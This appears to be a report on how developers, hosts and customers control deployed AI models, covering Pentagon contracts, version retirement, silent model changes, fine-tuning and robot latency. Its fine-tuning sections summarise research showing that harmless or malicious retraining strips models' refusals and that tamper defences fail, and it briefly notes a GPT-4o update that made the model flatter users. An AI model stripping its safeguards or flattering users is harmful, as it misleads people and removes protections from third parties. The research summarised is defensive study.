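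OpenAI seems to overstate its case when it concludes that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because this "would require edge deployment". A model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone that runs much simpler software. The connection might fail in battle, but it wouldn't always. The cloud-only rule only prevents the model from running on the weapon itself, so OpenAI still needs its classifiers and its contract to stop the model from directing the weapon remotely.

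The contract's limit on such weapons is narrow. It bars the model from independently directing them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. But in the passages OpenAI has published, only the Department's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date. The full contract, which OpenAI hasn't published, might show whether the other laws and policies are also fixed in their current form.

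Location does even less to prevent surveillance, because analysts would do that work in a data centre anyway, so OpenAI had to rely on the contract's wording. On March 2 it announced an added term that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. This closes much of the gap Amodei described. But the term covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the Department could argue that it came across information about Americans by accident during foreign intelligence work. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

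OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department broke the terms. But Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard defence contracts require a supplier to "proceed diligently" with its work until a dispute is resolved. A company that stopped early could itself be in breach, and it could lose later contracts because of a poor performance record. This rule doesn't cover every kind of defence agreement, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it applies here. OpenAI runs the safeguards, so it could still refuse service, but it might have to defend the refusal in court.

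Google's April agreement seems to leave the company with less control. Its full terms are classified, so the public knows them mainly through a report in The Information. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. It also provides that the model shouldn't power autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance inside the United States, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported that it gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

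The two companies also differ over filters. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called his employer's contract "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism seems fair given the reported wording, because "shouldn't" is weaker than "may not" and the contract apparently lets the government judge how much oversight is appropriate. Google responded in a statement published by 9to5Google that it remains committed to the principle that AI shouldn't be used for these purposes without human oversight.

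A developer's staff can sometimes impose a limit that its contract doesn't. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested. In 2026 about 600 employees signed a letter against the new agreement, but Google signed it. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from a Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware.

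A developer's refusal to supply a model for a particular place limits the customer only while the customer has no good alternative. The January memo calls for computing power "from datacenters to the edge", and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that avoiding dependence on one supplier is a priority. If OpenAI won't put a model on a drone, the Department can ask another company or download an open-weight model, which may be less capable but has no cloud-only rule.

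## Who decides when a deployed copy is updated or retired?

Developers regularly replace old model versions with new ones, so a customer can lose the model it relies on even if it keeps to its contract. On a hosted service, the developer or its cloud partner sets the retirement date, and the customer can at most stay on a particular version until then. On managed equipment such as an AWS AI Factory, the operator installs what the developer releases. With an air-gapped appliance, the supplier decides which versions exist, but the customer has some say over when it receives one. A copy held by the customer stays the same until the customer replaces it.

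### Choosing a version on a hosted service

A customer's program specifies a hosted model by name. Some names point to the newest version, so the model behind them can change at any time. Others refer to one fixed version, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and gives each updated version a new name. A business that has tested a fixed version can put off an upgrade, but only until the provider retires that version.

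| Service | How long a version stays | Minimum notice | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No general minimum | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Faster for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic | Usually at least a year, though the date is tentative | 60 days | Previews may have no date |
| Amazon Bedrock | Until a date on the model's information card; at least 12 months for models launched before September 7, 2026 | 6 months for most newer models, 45 days for others | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's rules |
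| Microsoft Azure | 18 months, or less for some developers' models | 60 days; 30 for previews | Emergency retirement for security or compliance reasons |

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. In January 2025 it gave them six months to stop using Claude 2, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 came with about two months' notice. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on January 22, 2027, 60 days after the announcement.

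OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the remaining fixed versions of GPT-4o, which will stop on January 14, 2027. That seems to be less notice than its rule for generally available models requires, and OpenAI gives no reason in its published schedule.

Cloud companies handle a model's retirement date differently. On Bedrock, requests to the retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Microsoft automatically moves most customers to a replacement. Customers can turn this off, but their service then stops working on the retirement date, which Microsoft won't extend. Customers who rent reserved capacity have to switch models themselves.

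The same version can therefore last longer with one host than with another. Microsoft moved its standard customers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on March 31, 2026. OpenAI plans to withdraw the same GPT-4o version from its own service more than nine months after that date.

AWS's published rules don't mention AI Factories. But AI Factories run Bedrock, so the same dates probably apply, and a bank with Claude in its own building could still have to change versions when AWS tells it to.

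### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, saying they preferred the old model's warmer manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI removed it again on February 13, 2026, according to Gend's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. That month, OpenAI also withdrew the chat version it offered to programmers, after roughly three months' notice, VentureBeat reported.

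These users could only try to persuade OpenAI, whereas people who have downloaded gpt-oss-120b can keep using it for as long as they like.

Developers have reason to retire models that some people still want, because each model takes up computing capacity. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model hurts researchers, who can no longer repeat or extend their studies of it.

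In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps a report with the weights. Only Anthropic could reverse a retirement, and it hopes to make old models available again at some point. A customer whose product depends on Opus 4.5 will still have to move to another model by January.

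### When a model changes but its name doesn't

An update can change a hosted model a lot. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Their study is the best-known early evidence cited for customers' long-held suspicion that hosted models change without notice, but it did not show a secret change, because OpenAI had openly released these as different versions.

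More recent work has the same difficulty when it identifies a model by a name that the provider can reassign to another version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A customer would want to know about this change, but OpenAI had never promised that the name would stay with one version.

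Open-weight models allow a stricter test, because researchers can run the published weights themselves and compare the results with a company's hosted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing*. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so the researchers couldn't just check whether two answers matched. They collected many answers from both sources and measured how closely pairs agreed, position by position. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as much as it resembles other answers from its own source.

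In trials on deliberately altered models, the test typically caught the alteration 77% of the time, using about ten answers to each prompt. Researchers then ran it on 31 hosted Llama services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unaltered services would flag one or two out of 31, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

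A company can cause a difference without cheating its customers, for example by storing the weights with fewer bits to save money or by using different settings for choosing words. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that allows for such differences between honest companies. The test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of samples from any of 26 honest services. When a company swapped in another model for one answer in ten, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

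This kind of test doesn't work for closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o, because their developers haven't published the weights. An outsider can only compare a closed model with its earlier behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. Before choosing each piece of text, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded these numbers.

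The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server works on several requests at once. So the researchers averaged them over one 24-hour period and compared the result with the next. If a_i and b_i are the two averages for candidate i, and there are n candidates, the size of the change is

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|.

They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that model. An S of 1 means that probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. Tracking one model this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

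They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies, 34 of them to open-weight models hosted by companies that mostly hadn't trained them. They tracked 19 models on OpenAI's own service and found no suspected changes there, but they found one in GPT-4o on Azure. Two of the companies they asked about earlier changes declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

This is good evidence that hosted copies change without an announcement, but the method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or serving software. It also works only on services that report probabilities, so it didn't cover Claude. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a smaller experiment on a fixed version of GPT-4o, in which an effect present in all eight runs in May 2026 was gone in eight more runs in June. The paper calls a silent update "the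 only plausible explanation", but a change in the serving software could also explain it, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed either.

Customers who buy through an intermediary face the added risk that the model they receive may not be the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to provide leading models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of the official service.

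### Faults in the software around Claude

A hosted model can get worse even if nobody changes its weights. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied to users' complaints that Claude had changed, saying that every server loaded the same file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024).

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5, but a routine change later that month raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard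 the most likely next word.

Anthropic said it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand. But its usual tests missed the faults, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have revealed them. The routing problem also affected some customers on Bedrock. A promise not to update the weights or configuration behind a model name is useful, but it doesn't guarantee the same answers every day.

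A customer that holds the weights can be more certain that the model hasn't changed, because it can check the file's fingerprint. It also decides when to change the serving software, and if the answers get worse after a change, it can go back to the old software without asking anyone.

### Reasons to keep an old version

A new version isn't always better for a particular customer. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. In 40 comparisons, the score changed by an average of 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

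Upgrading a model can also break the software built around it. In a small manual test of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some added explanations when the user had asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A person would easily notice these mistakes, but they could stop a program that expects answers in a fixed format. An insurer that has spent months checking how a model reads claims has good reason to avoid repeating that work just because the developer has released a new version.

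A frozen copy keeps its flaws as well as its tested behaviour. If someone finds a prompt that gets past the model's training, it will keep working on that copy until the operator adds a filter or installs a new version, and the operator may never hear about the problem. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* raises this concern about classified networks, where isolation keeps attackers out but also slows repairs.

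### How far behind does a slow approval leave a customer?

Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months, and a customer takes three months to test and approve each one. The customer starts testing each version on the day it comes out and can test two at once.

A version that comes out at the start of January goes into use at the start of April, when it is three months old. The next version comes out in March, and the customer approves it in June, when the January version is five months old. The version in use is therefore always between three and five months old, averaging four.

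The January version is one release behind throughout April because the March version is newer. The developer releases another version in May, so the customer is two releases behind until it upgrades in June. After the upgrade, the customer is one release behind again.

In general, if approval takes A months and releases come every R months, the version in use is between A and A + R months old. More frequent releases keep the customer's version slightly newer on average, but also put it more releases behind. If the customer can test only one version at a time, and always tests the newest one available after finishing the last, its version will be up to seven months old and up to three releases behind.

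Two months is a realistic interval between releases. Judging by its retirement table, Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February 5 and September 22, 2026, about 57 days apart on average. How much a four-month delay in updating matters depends on the task. An old version may read insurance claims well enough, but it might be inadequate for defending a network against attackers who use the newest models.

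On a hosted service, slow approval can instead leave a customer without an approved version of a model. Microsoft's clouds for US government customers usually offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. An agency that needs three months to approve the new version would have no approved version for about two months.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo tells officials to arrange for the military to receive the latest models within 30 days of public release. It makes this "a primary procurement criterion" and objects to working with models that are "months or years old". If a new model came out every two months and each arrived at the 30-day limit, the Department's version would be between one and three months old, and it would have the newest model half the time.

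The memo sets a goal but isn't evidence that the Department meets it. Officials have to report on deployment speed to the deputy secretary every month, but the Department doesn't appear to have published the figures.

Approving a new supplier appears to take much longer, judging by the public record on GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for commercial models. When the portal opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models arrived on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This was for unclassified work, where approval should be easier than on a secret network. But adding a new company's product probably takes more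 work than updating an existing one, so later versions could arrive much faster.

To shorten the process, the Department has been testing AI agents that do some of the paperwork for approving software, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. That could save weeks without weakening the tests of the model itself. If the Department cuts those tests instead, it will be less likely to find an unwanted restriction or a hidden behaviour in a new version. Judge Lin relied on the Department's tests when she found that Anthropic posed little risk of sabotage. The memo accepts some of this danger, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

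### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Ordinary software has a longer record of what happens when customers have to install their own updates. Customers can use SharePoint, Microsoft's product for sharing documents within an organisation, as a hosted service or run it on their own servers.

On July 8, 2025, Microsoft released fixes for two flaws in the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers. Attackers found a way around the fixes, and on July 19 Microsoft warned that they were breaking into servers. It released new fixes over the next two days. The security company Eye Security eventually counted about 400 compromised systems. The hosted version, SharePoint Online, was not vulnerable.

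Each customer had to install the new fixes itself. The fixes weren't always enough, because the attackers had stolen secret keys from some servers and could use them to get back in, so Microsoft told customers to change the keys as well. Organisations that had a small technical staff, or didn't see the warning over the weekend, stayed exposed for longer.

The same could happen to a company that runs its own AI model, because the serving software has flaws like any other software, and someone has to notice each fix and install it. The SharePoint case is weaker evidence about the model itself. Microsoft could write a fix in days, but a flaw in a model's weights may need new training, and a filter may only partly cover it.

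The attacks also don't prove that hosting is safer overall. SharePoint Online was unaffected because it didn't have the flaw, so the case doesn't show how quickly Microsoft would have fixed it. The attackers also reached their victims over the internet, which wouldn't have worked against an air-gapped server. And a fault in a hosted service can reach every customer at once, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

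## Who may retrain a copy, and what happens to its safeguards?

A customer can change how a model behaves by fine-tuning it on examples of its own, if the developer allows this or can't prevent it. An insurer might train a model on 20,000 old claims and its staff's decisions on them, so that the model learns the company's rules. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless, so it matters who does the training and who checks the result.

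### Fine-tuning through a hosted service

The customer uploads example prompts, each with the desired answer. The host trains a version of the model on its own servers and gives it a new name that only this customer can use. The customer never receives the weights.

The host of a model can read the examples used to fine-tune it, and the host isn't always the developer. When AWS began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock in 2024, it ran the training itself and didn't share customers' examples with Anthropic.

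The host can also refuse to train on harmful examples. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), which tested several companies' fine-tuning services, found that OpenAI and Bedrock screened the data but Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening can miss harmful data that people have disguised as harmless, but a host can also test the finished model before the customer uses it and keep filtering live requests afterwards.

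A contract may give the customer ownership of its custom version of a model, but the customer can't move that version to another host. How long the version works also depends on the base model's retirement schedule. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Azure lists two dates for each base model. Customers can't train new versions after the first date, and their existing versions stop working after the second. The customer still has its training examples but has to pay to train again on a newer model.

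### Adding a small set of weights

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers train only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that adjusts the model's calculations.

A model's weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. For an input x, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, the model now calculates

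Wx + B(Ax).

A reduces the 4,096 numbers to 16 (the adapter's rank), and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, which the model adds to its usual result. A and B each hold 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together, about 0.8% as many as W holds. At 16 bits per number, they take up about 0.26 megabytes, compared with 34 for W.

A large model has hundreds of such matrices, and engineers can add adapters to some or all of them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that training less than 1% of a model's weights typically improves its performance a lot.

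This method suits managed equipment because the adapter contains only a change to the model. A supplier could let a bank train an adapter inside a sealed machine, on data that never leaves the building, without letting the bank read the base weights. The bank could own the adapter and take a copy away. But the adapter only works with the exact weights it was trained on, so it becomes useless when the supplier replaces the base model.

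Outside app developers can already train adapters for the model that runs on Apple's phones, according to the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). Apple told them that year to train a new adapter for every new version of the model.

An adapter can still weaken the model's refusals even when a seal protects the weights from copying. If the developer can't see the bank's training examples, it can't screen them itself. It could instead put an automatic screen inside the sealed software, or have the machine load only adapters that pass a safety test. Either measure would limit how the customer can train the model.

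### Training a copy the customer holds

A customer that holds the weights can change all of them. This takes much more memory than running the model, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, so the trillion-weight model from the earlier example would need 16,000 GB, or at least 12 DGX B200 servers, although its 8-bit version runs on one. Many customers that hold weights therefore use adapters too.

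Nobody outside sees the training data unless the customer shares it. The customer can move the retrained model to any suitable machine and keep it after the developer retires the base model. The original licence may still limit how the customer uses it, and under EU law, enough retraining can make the customer a provider with its own duties.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Adapter on managed equipment | Full training of a customer-held copy |
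| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the data | Customer and host | Customer; operator (varies) | Customer |
| Who owns the result | Depends on the contract; host keeps the weights | Customer may own the adapter, but not the base model | Customer, within the base model's licence |
| Who can take it elsewhere | Host | Customer (varies), but it needs the same base model | Customer |
| Does it survive the base model's retirement? | No, though it may get extra time | No | Yes |

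### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted, and of Meta's Llama 2. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also made the models more willing to answer dangerous requests, though to a lesser degree. Other researchers have since found the same effect in many open-weight models.

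Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that a small amount of harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

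A careful company probably faces less danger than these numbers suggest, because the training also damaged the models. Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples, and to 28% after 5,000, when guessing would score 25%. An insurer would notice the damage and wouldn't use such a model.

The results for adapters are more worrying because those models stayed useful. With an adapter trained on 100 examples, Llama answered only 2.4% of the harmful requests, fewer than before. With 5,000 examples it answered 44.8%, while its knowledge score was still 65%. A company could easily deploy that model without realising that its refusals had weakened. Qwen answered far fewer of the harmful requests after 5,000 examples, at 9.1%.

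Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the effect varies between models. They trained adapters for four small models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and science questions, and tested the results with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved. Both 8-billion-weight models ended up about as safe as they started. The smallest model became less safe, and the fourth, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, became safer.

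They also found a problem with how researchers measure safety. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also answered harmful requests that way, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Guo and colleagues trained on ordinary written answers, so this mistake is less likely in their experiment, but it is a reason to read some of the answers before trusting a percentage.

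Fine-tuning a model for a practical purpose, such as medicine, can weaken its safeguards. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure.

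Retraining doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made three model families less safe but made one, UltraMedical, safer.

### Can the customer repair the damage?

Guo and colleagues found that training on harmless data mostly overrides a model's refusals without erasing them. They ran the same harmful prompts through the original and retrained versions of Llama, and copied the original's internal state at the last layer into the retrained version. This restored about 97% of the original's preference for refusing.

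Repairing the safeguards also took little data. Ten examples of proper refusals brought harmful answers down to 0% in models that had trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models that had trained on 5,000. Harmful training may be harder to undo. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested a model that handles images and text and found that later harmless training only partly removed the harmful behaviour the model had learned.

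Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present *SafeTune*, a set of software tools for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. They argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to notice damage to the safeguards, because the problem is in the new copy and not in the one the developer released. A host can test every custom version on its service, but only the customer can test a copy it holds itself, and that customer may have no safety staff or may want the refusals gone.

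### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they are applied. A developer can strengthen a model before release, and whoever runs the fine-tuning can protect the model's refusals during training or repair them afterwards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for example, treats the loss of refusals as a kind of forgetting, and adapts methods for teaching a model new skills without erasing old ones. A host can apply such a method to every customer's training, but a developer that has given away the weights can't make anyone use it, so it can only build in protection before release.

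Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which already had special defences. For each combination, they searched for the settings that did the most harm without lowering the model's score on a general ability test by more than 10%. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

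The models in the main test had at most 8 billion weights, but being larger doesn't seem to protect a model. In smaller trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a similar result for Kimi K2.5, a much larger Chinese open-weight model. An expert reportedly cut its refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing.

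None of the defences withstood full-strength attacks. One, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the general ability test from about 45% to 18%. Other defences did better when the researchers limited the attacker to short training with little harmful data. Booster, for example, cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model.

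Defences meant to preserve a model's safeguards through retraining may help honest customers more than they hinder attackers. After harmless training, the average harm score was 0.26 with one such defence and 0.35 without it, but the defence made almost no difference after malicious training. A hospital that fine-tunes a defended model might keep more of the model's refusals without doing anything extra.

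Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. Fine-tuning can bring back a refused answer that the model already contains, but a filtered model has to be trained on the subject with new material. The filtered models resisted more retraining than earlier studies had tried. But they can still use dangerous information in the prompt, and filtering is harder for skills such as programming, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

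Claims that a safeguard can survive retraining need outside testing. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps, but outside testers usually break the best ones within several hundred.

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that people would remove its safeguards. It retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version was below its threshold for high risk. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. The result depends on how skilled OpenAI's testers were, but it is more informative than a test of the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away.

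### The offer from Palantir and NVIDIA

Some vendors now offer retraining rights as a selling point. In June 2026 the defence contractor Palantir and the chip maker NVIDIA announced a product for US government agencies based on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open-weight models. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can run customised versions on their own machines, including air-gapped ones, train them on their own data, and keep "full ownership of the resulting models", including the weights.

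This arrangement is nearly the opposite of Claude Gov, where the developer trains the model and the government waits for the next version. An agency that owns its retrained weights can keep them if it has a dispute with NVIDIA. Leaving Palantir may be harder, because Palantir's software controls which data the model can use.

NVIDIA gives up little by making this offer, because Nemotron's weights are already public and NVIDIA earns its money mainly from chips, which agencies need to train and run the models. Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving away their main product if they made the same offer. NVIDIA calls the results "frontier-quality", but the announcement includes no test scores to support that.

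The agencies would also take over checking safeguards. NVIDIA expects them to keep improving their models with new data and feedback, so they would have to test repeatedly whether the models had stopped refusing requests they used to refuse. On an air-gapped network, no outside company would notice if the agencies skipped these tests.

### Models that the developer customises

A developer can also retrain a model for a customer, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 on American case law for Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The customer gets a more specialised model than it could easily make itself, and the developer can repeat its safety tests before delivery. But the customer must ask the developer to make every further change.

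### What Apple may do with Gemini

Apple appears to have much broader rights, but the contract isn't public. In January 2026 Google and Apple (2026) announced a multi-year deal under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The short statement didn't mention retraining.

In March, The Information reported that Apple could fine-tune Gemini and had "complete access" to it in Apple's own data centres. One unnamed person with direct knowledge of the deal said Apple could also use Gemini to produce smaller models (quoted in Gruber, 2026), a method called distillation. *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (MacRumors, 2026) says Apple can train these models on Gemini's reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission.

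Apple's executives confirmed in June that the company distils Gemini. Amar Subramanya, Apple's AI vice president, said Apple had refined four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026).

That confirms the part of The Information's report about smaller models, but not the part about access to Gemini itself. Distillation needs only a model's answers, so Apple could have done it without holding Gemini's weights. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. In October Apple told reporters that its new Siri "is not Gemini", although it relies on Google's training technology, according to Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026). Neither statement rules out that Apple started from a special version of Gemini. Apple describes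 the five models only as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

Two of the five models run on Apple's devices, two run on Apple's own servers, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. Describing the arrangement as Gemini running on Apple's servers is therefore misleading.

Apple still controls the software on these Google-owned servers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its devices will send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved, which they check with attestation. This reverses the arrangement for the connected Gemini appliance, where the customer owns the hardware and Google controls the software. Google could presumably still turn off the servers Apple uses.

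Apple also trains the models' safety behaviour and tests it in different languages, so it decides what they refuse. Few other customers could negotiate such terms. Expansión puts the price at $1 billion a year, but Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) notes that the companies haven't disclosed the deal's full value.

If the partnership ended, Google would have no obvious technical way to disable the models already on people's phones. The unpublished contract would determine whether Apple could legally keep using and retraining them.

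## Who controls a model built into a machine that must react in milliseconds?

Apple could run all its models on servers, but it puts two of them on its devices, where they can work without a connection. The designers of a robot or a car have less choice, because their machine may have to act before a response from a server could arrive. At least part of the model therefore has to be inside the machine.

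### How long an answer takes to arrive

A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to reach a server 1,000 km away and come back, which is half the available time, even before the server calculates anything. During a delay of 100 milliseconds, a car travelling at 108 km/h moves 3 metres.

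Despite these figures, the model does not always have to be on board. Chips in data centres are so much faster than chips in robots that a server can still respond sooner. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates the delay for π0, a robot model with 2.7 billion weights. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements.

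| Where π0 runs | Time per answer | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's own chip | 53 ms | 1.6 m |
| Nearby server, over WiFi 7 | 8 ms | 0.3 m |
| Nearby server, over 5G | 28 ms | 0.8 m |
| Nearby server, over 4G | 73 ms | 2.2 m |
| Distant cloud server, over 4G | 273 ms | 8.2 m |

The server's advantage grows with the size of the model. Ignoring network delay, a version with 9.1 billion weights would give about 4 answers a second on the robot's chip and 74 on the server's. A version with 81 billion weights wouldn't fit on the robot's chip. Four answers a second is below both the 10 that Jiang and colleagues treat as acceptable and the minimum for real-time control in *RoboECC* (2026), which is above 30.

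These calculations are optimistic, and they assume a constant network delay. Real delay varies, which engineers call jitter, and connections sometimes fail completely, for example in a tunnel. Suppose a robot requests 50 answers a second, and 999 out of 1,000 arrive on time but one takes a full second. About every 20 seconds, the robot would have to freeze or act on old information for a second. That may be fine for folding towels but not for driving on a motorway. The worst delays are therefore a stronger reason than the average delay for putting a model on board.

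Robots can avoid part of the problem by asking for several movements at once. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a robot arm that received 25 movements, carried them out at 20 a second, and then waited for the next batch. If a batch has S movements, each movement takes Δt seconds, and the answer takes L seconds to arrive, the arm makes on average

S / (L + S × Δt)

movements a second. With an L of 0.11 seconds, this gives 25 / (0.11 + 1.25), or 18.4. With 3.65 seconds it gives 5.1. In the experiment the arm managed 17.7 and 5.0. But it spent 1.25 seconds on each batch without getting new directions, so it could reach for the wrong place if someone moved the cup it was picking up.

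### Fast and slow models

Designers commonly divide the work between a large, slow model that interprets the scene and a small, fast one that moves the body. The small model has to run on the machine, but the large one can run on the machine or in the cloud.

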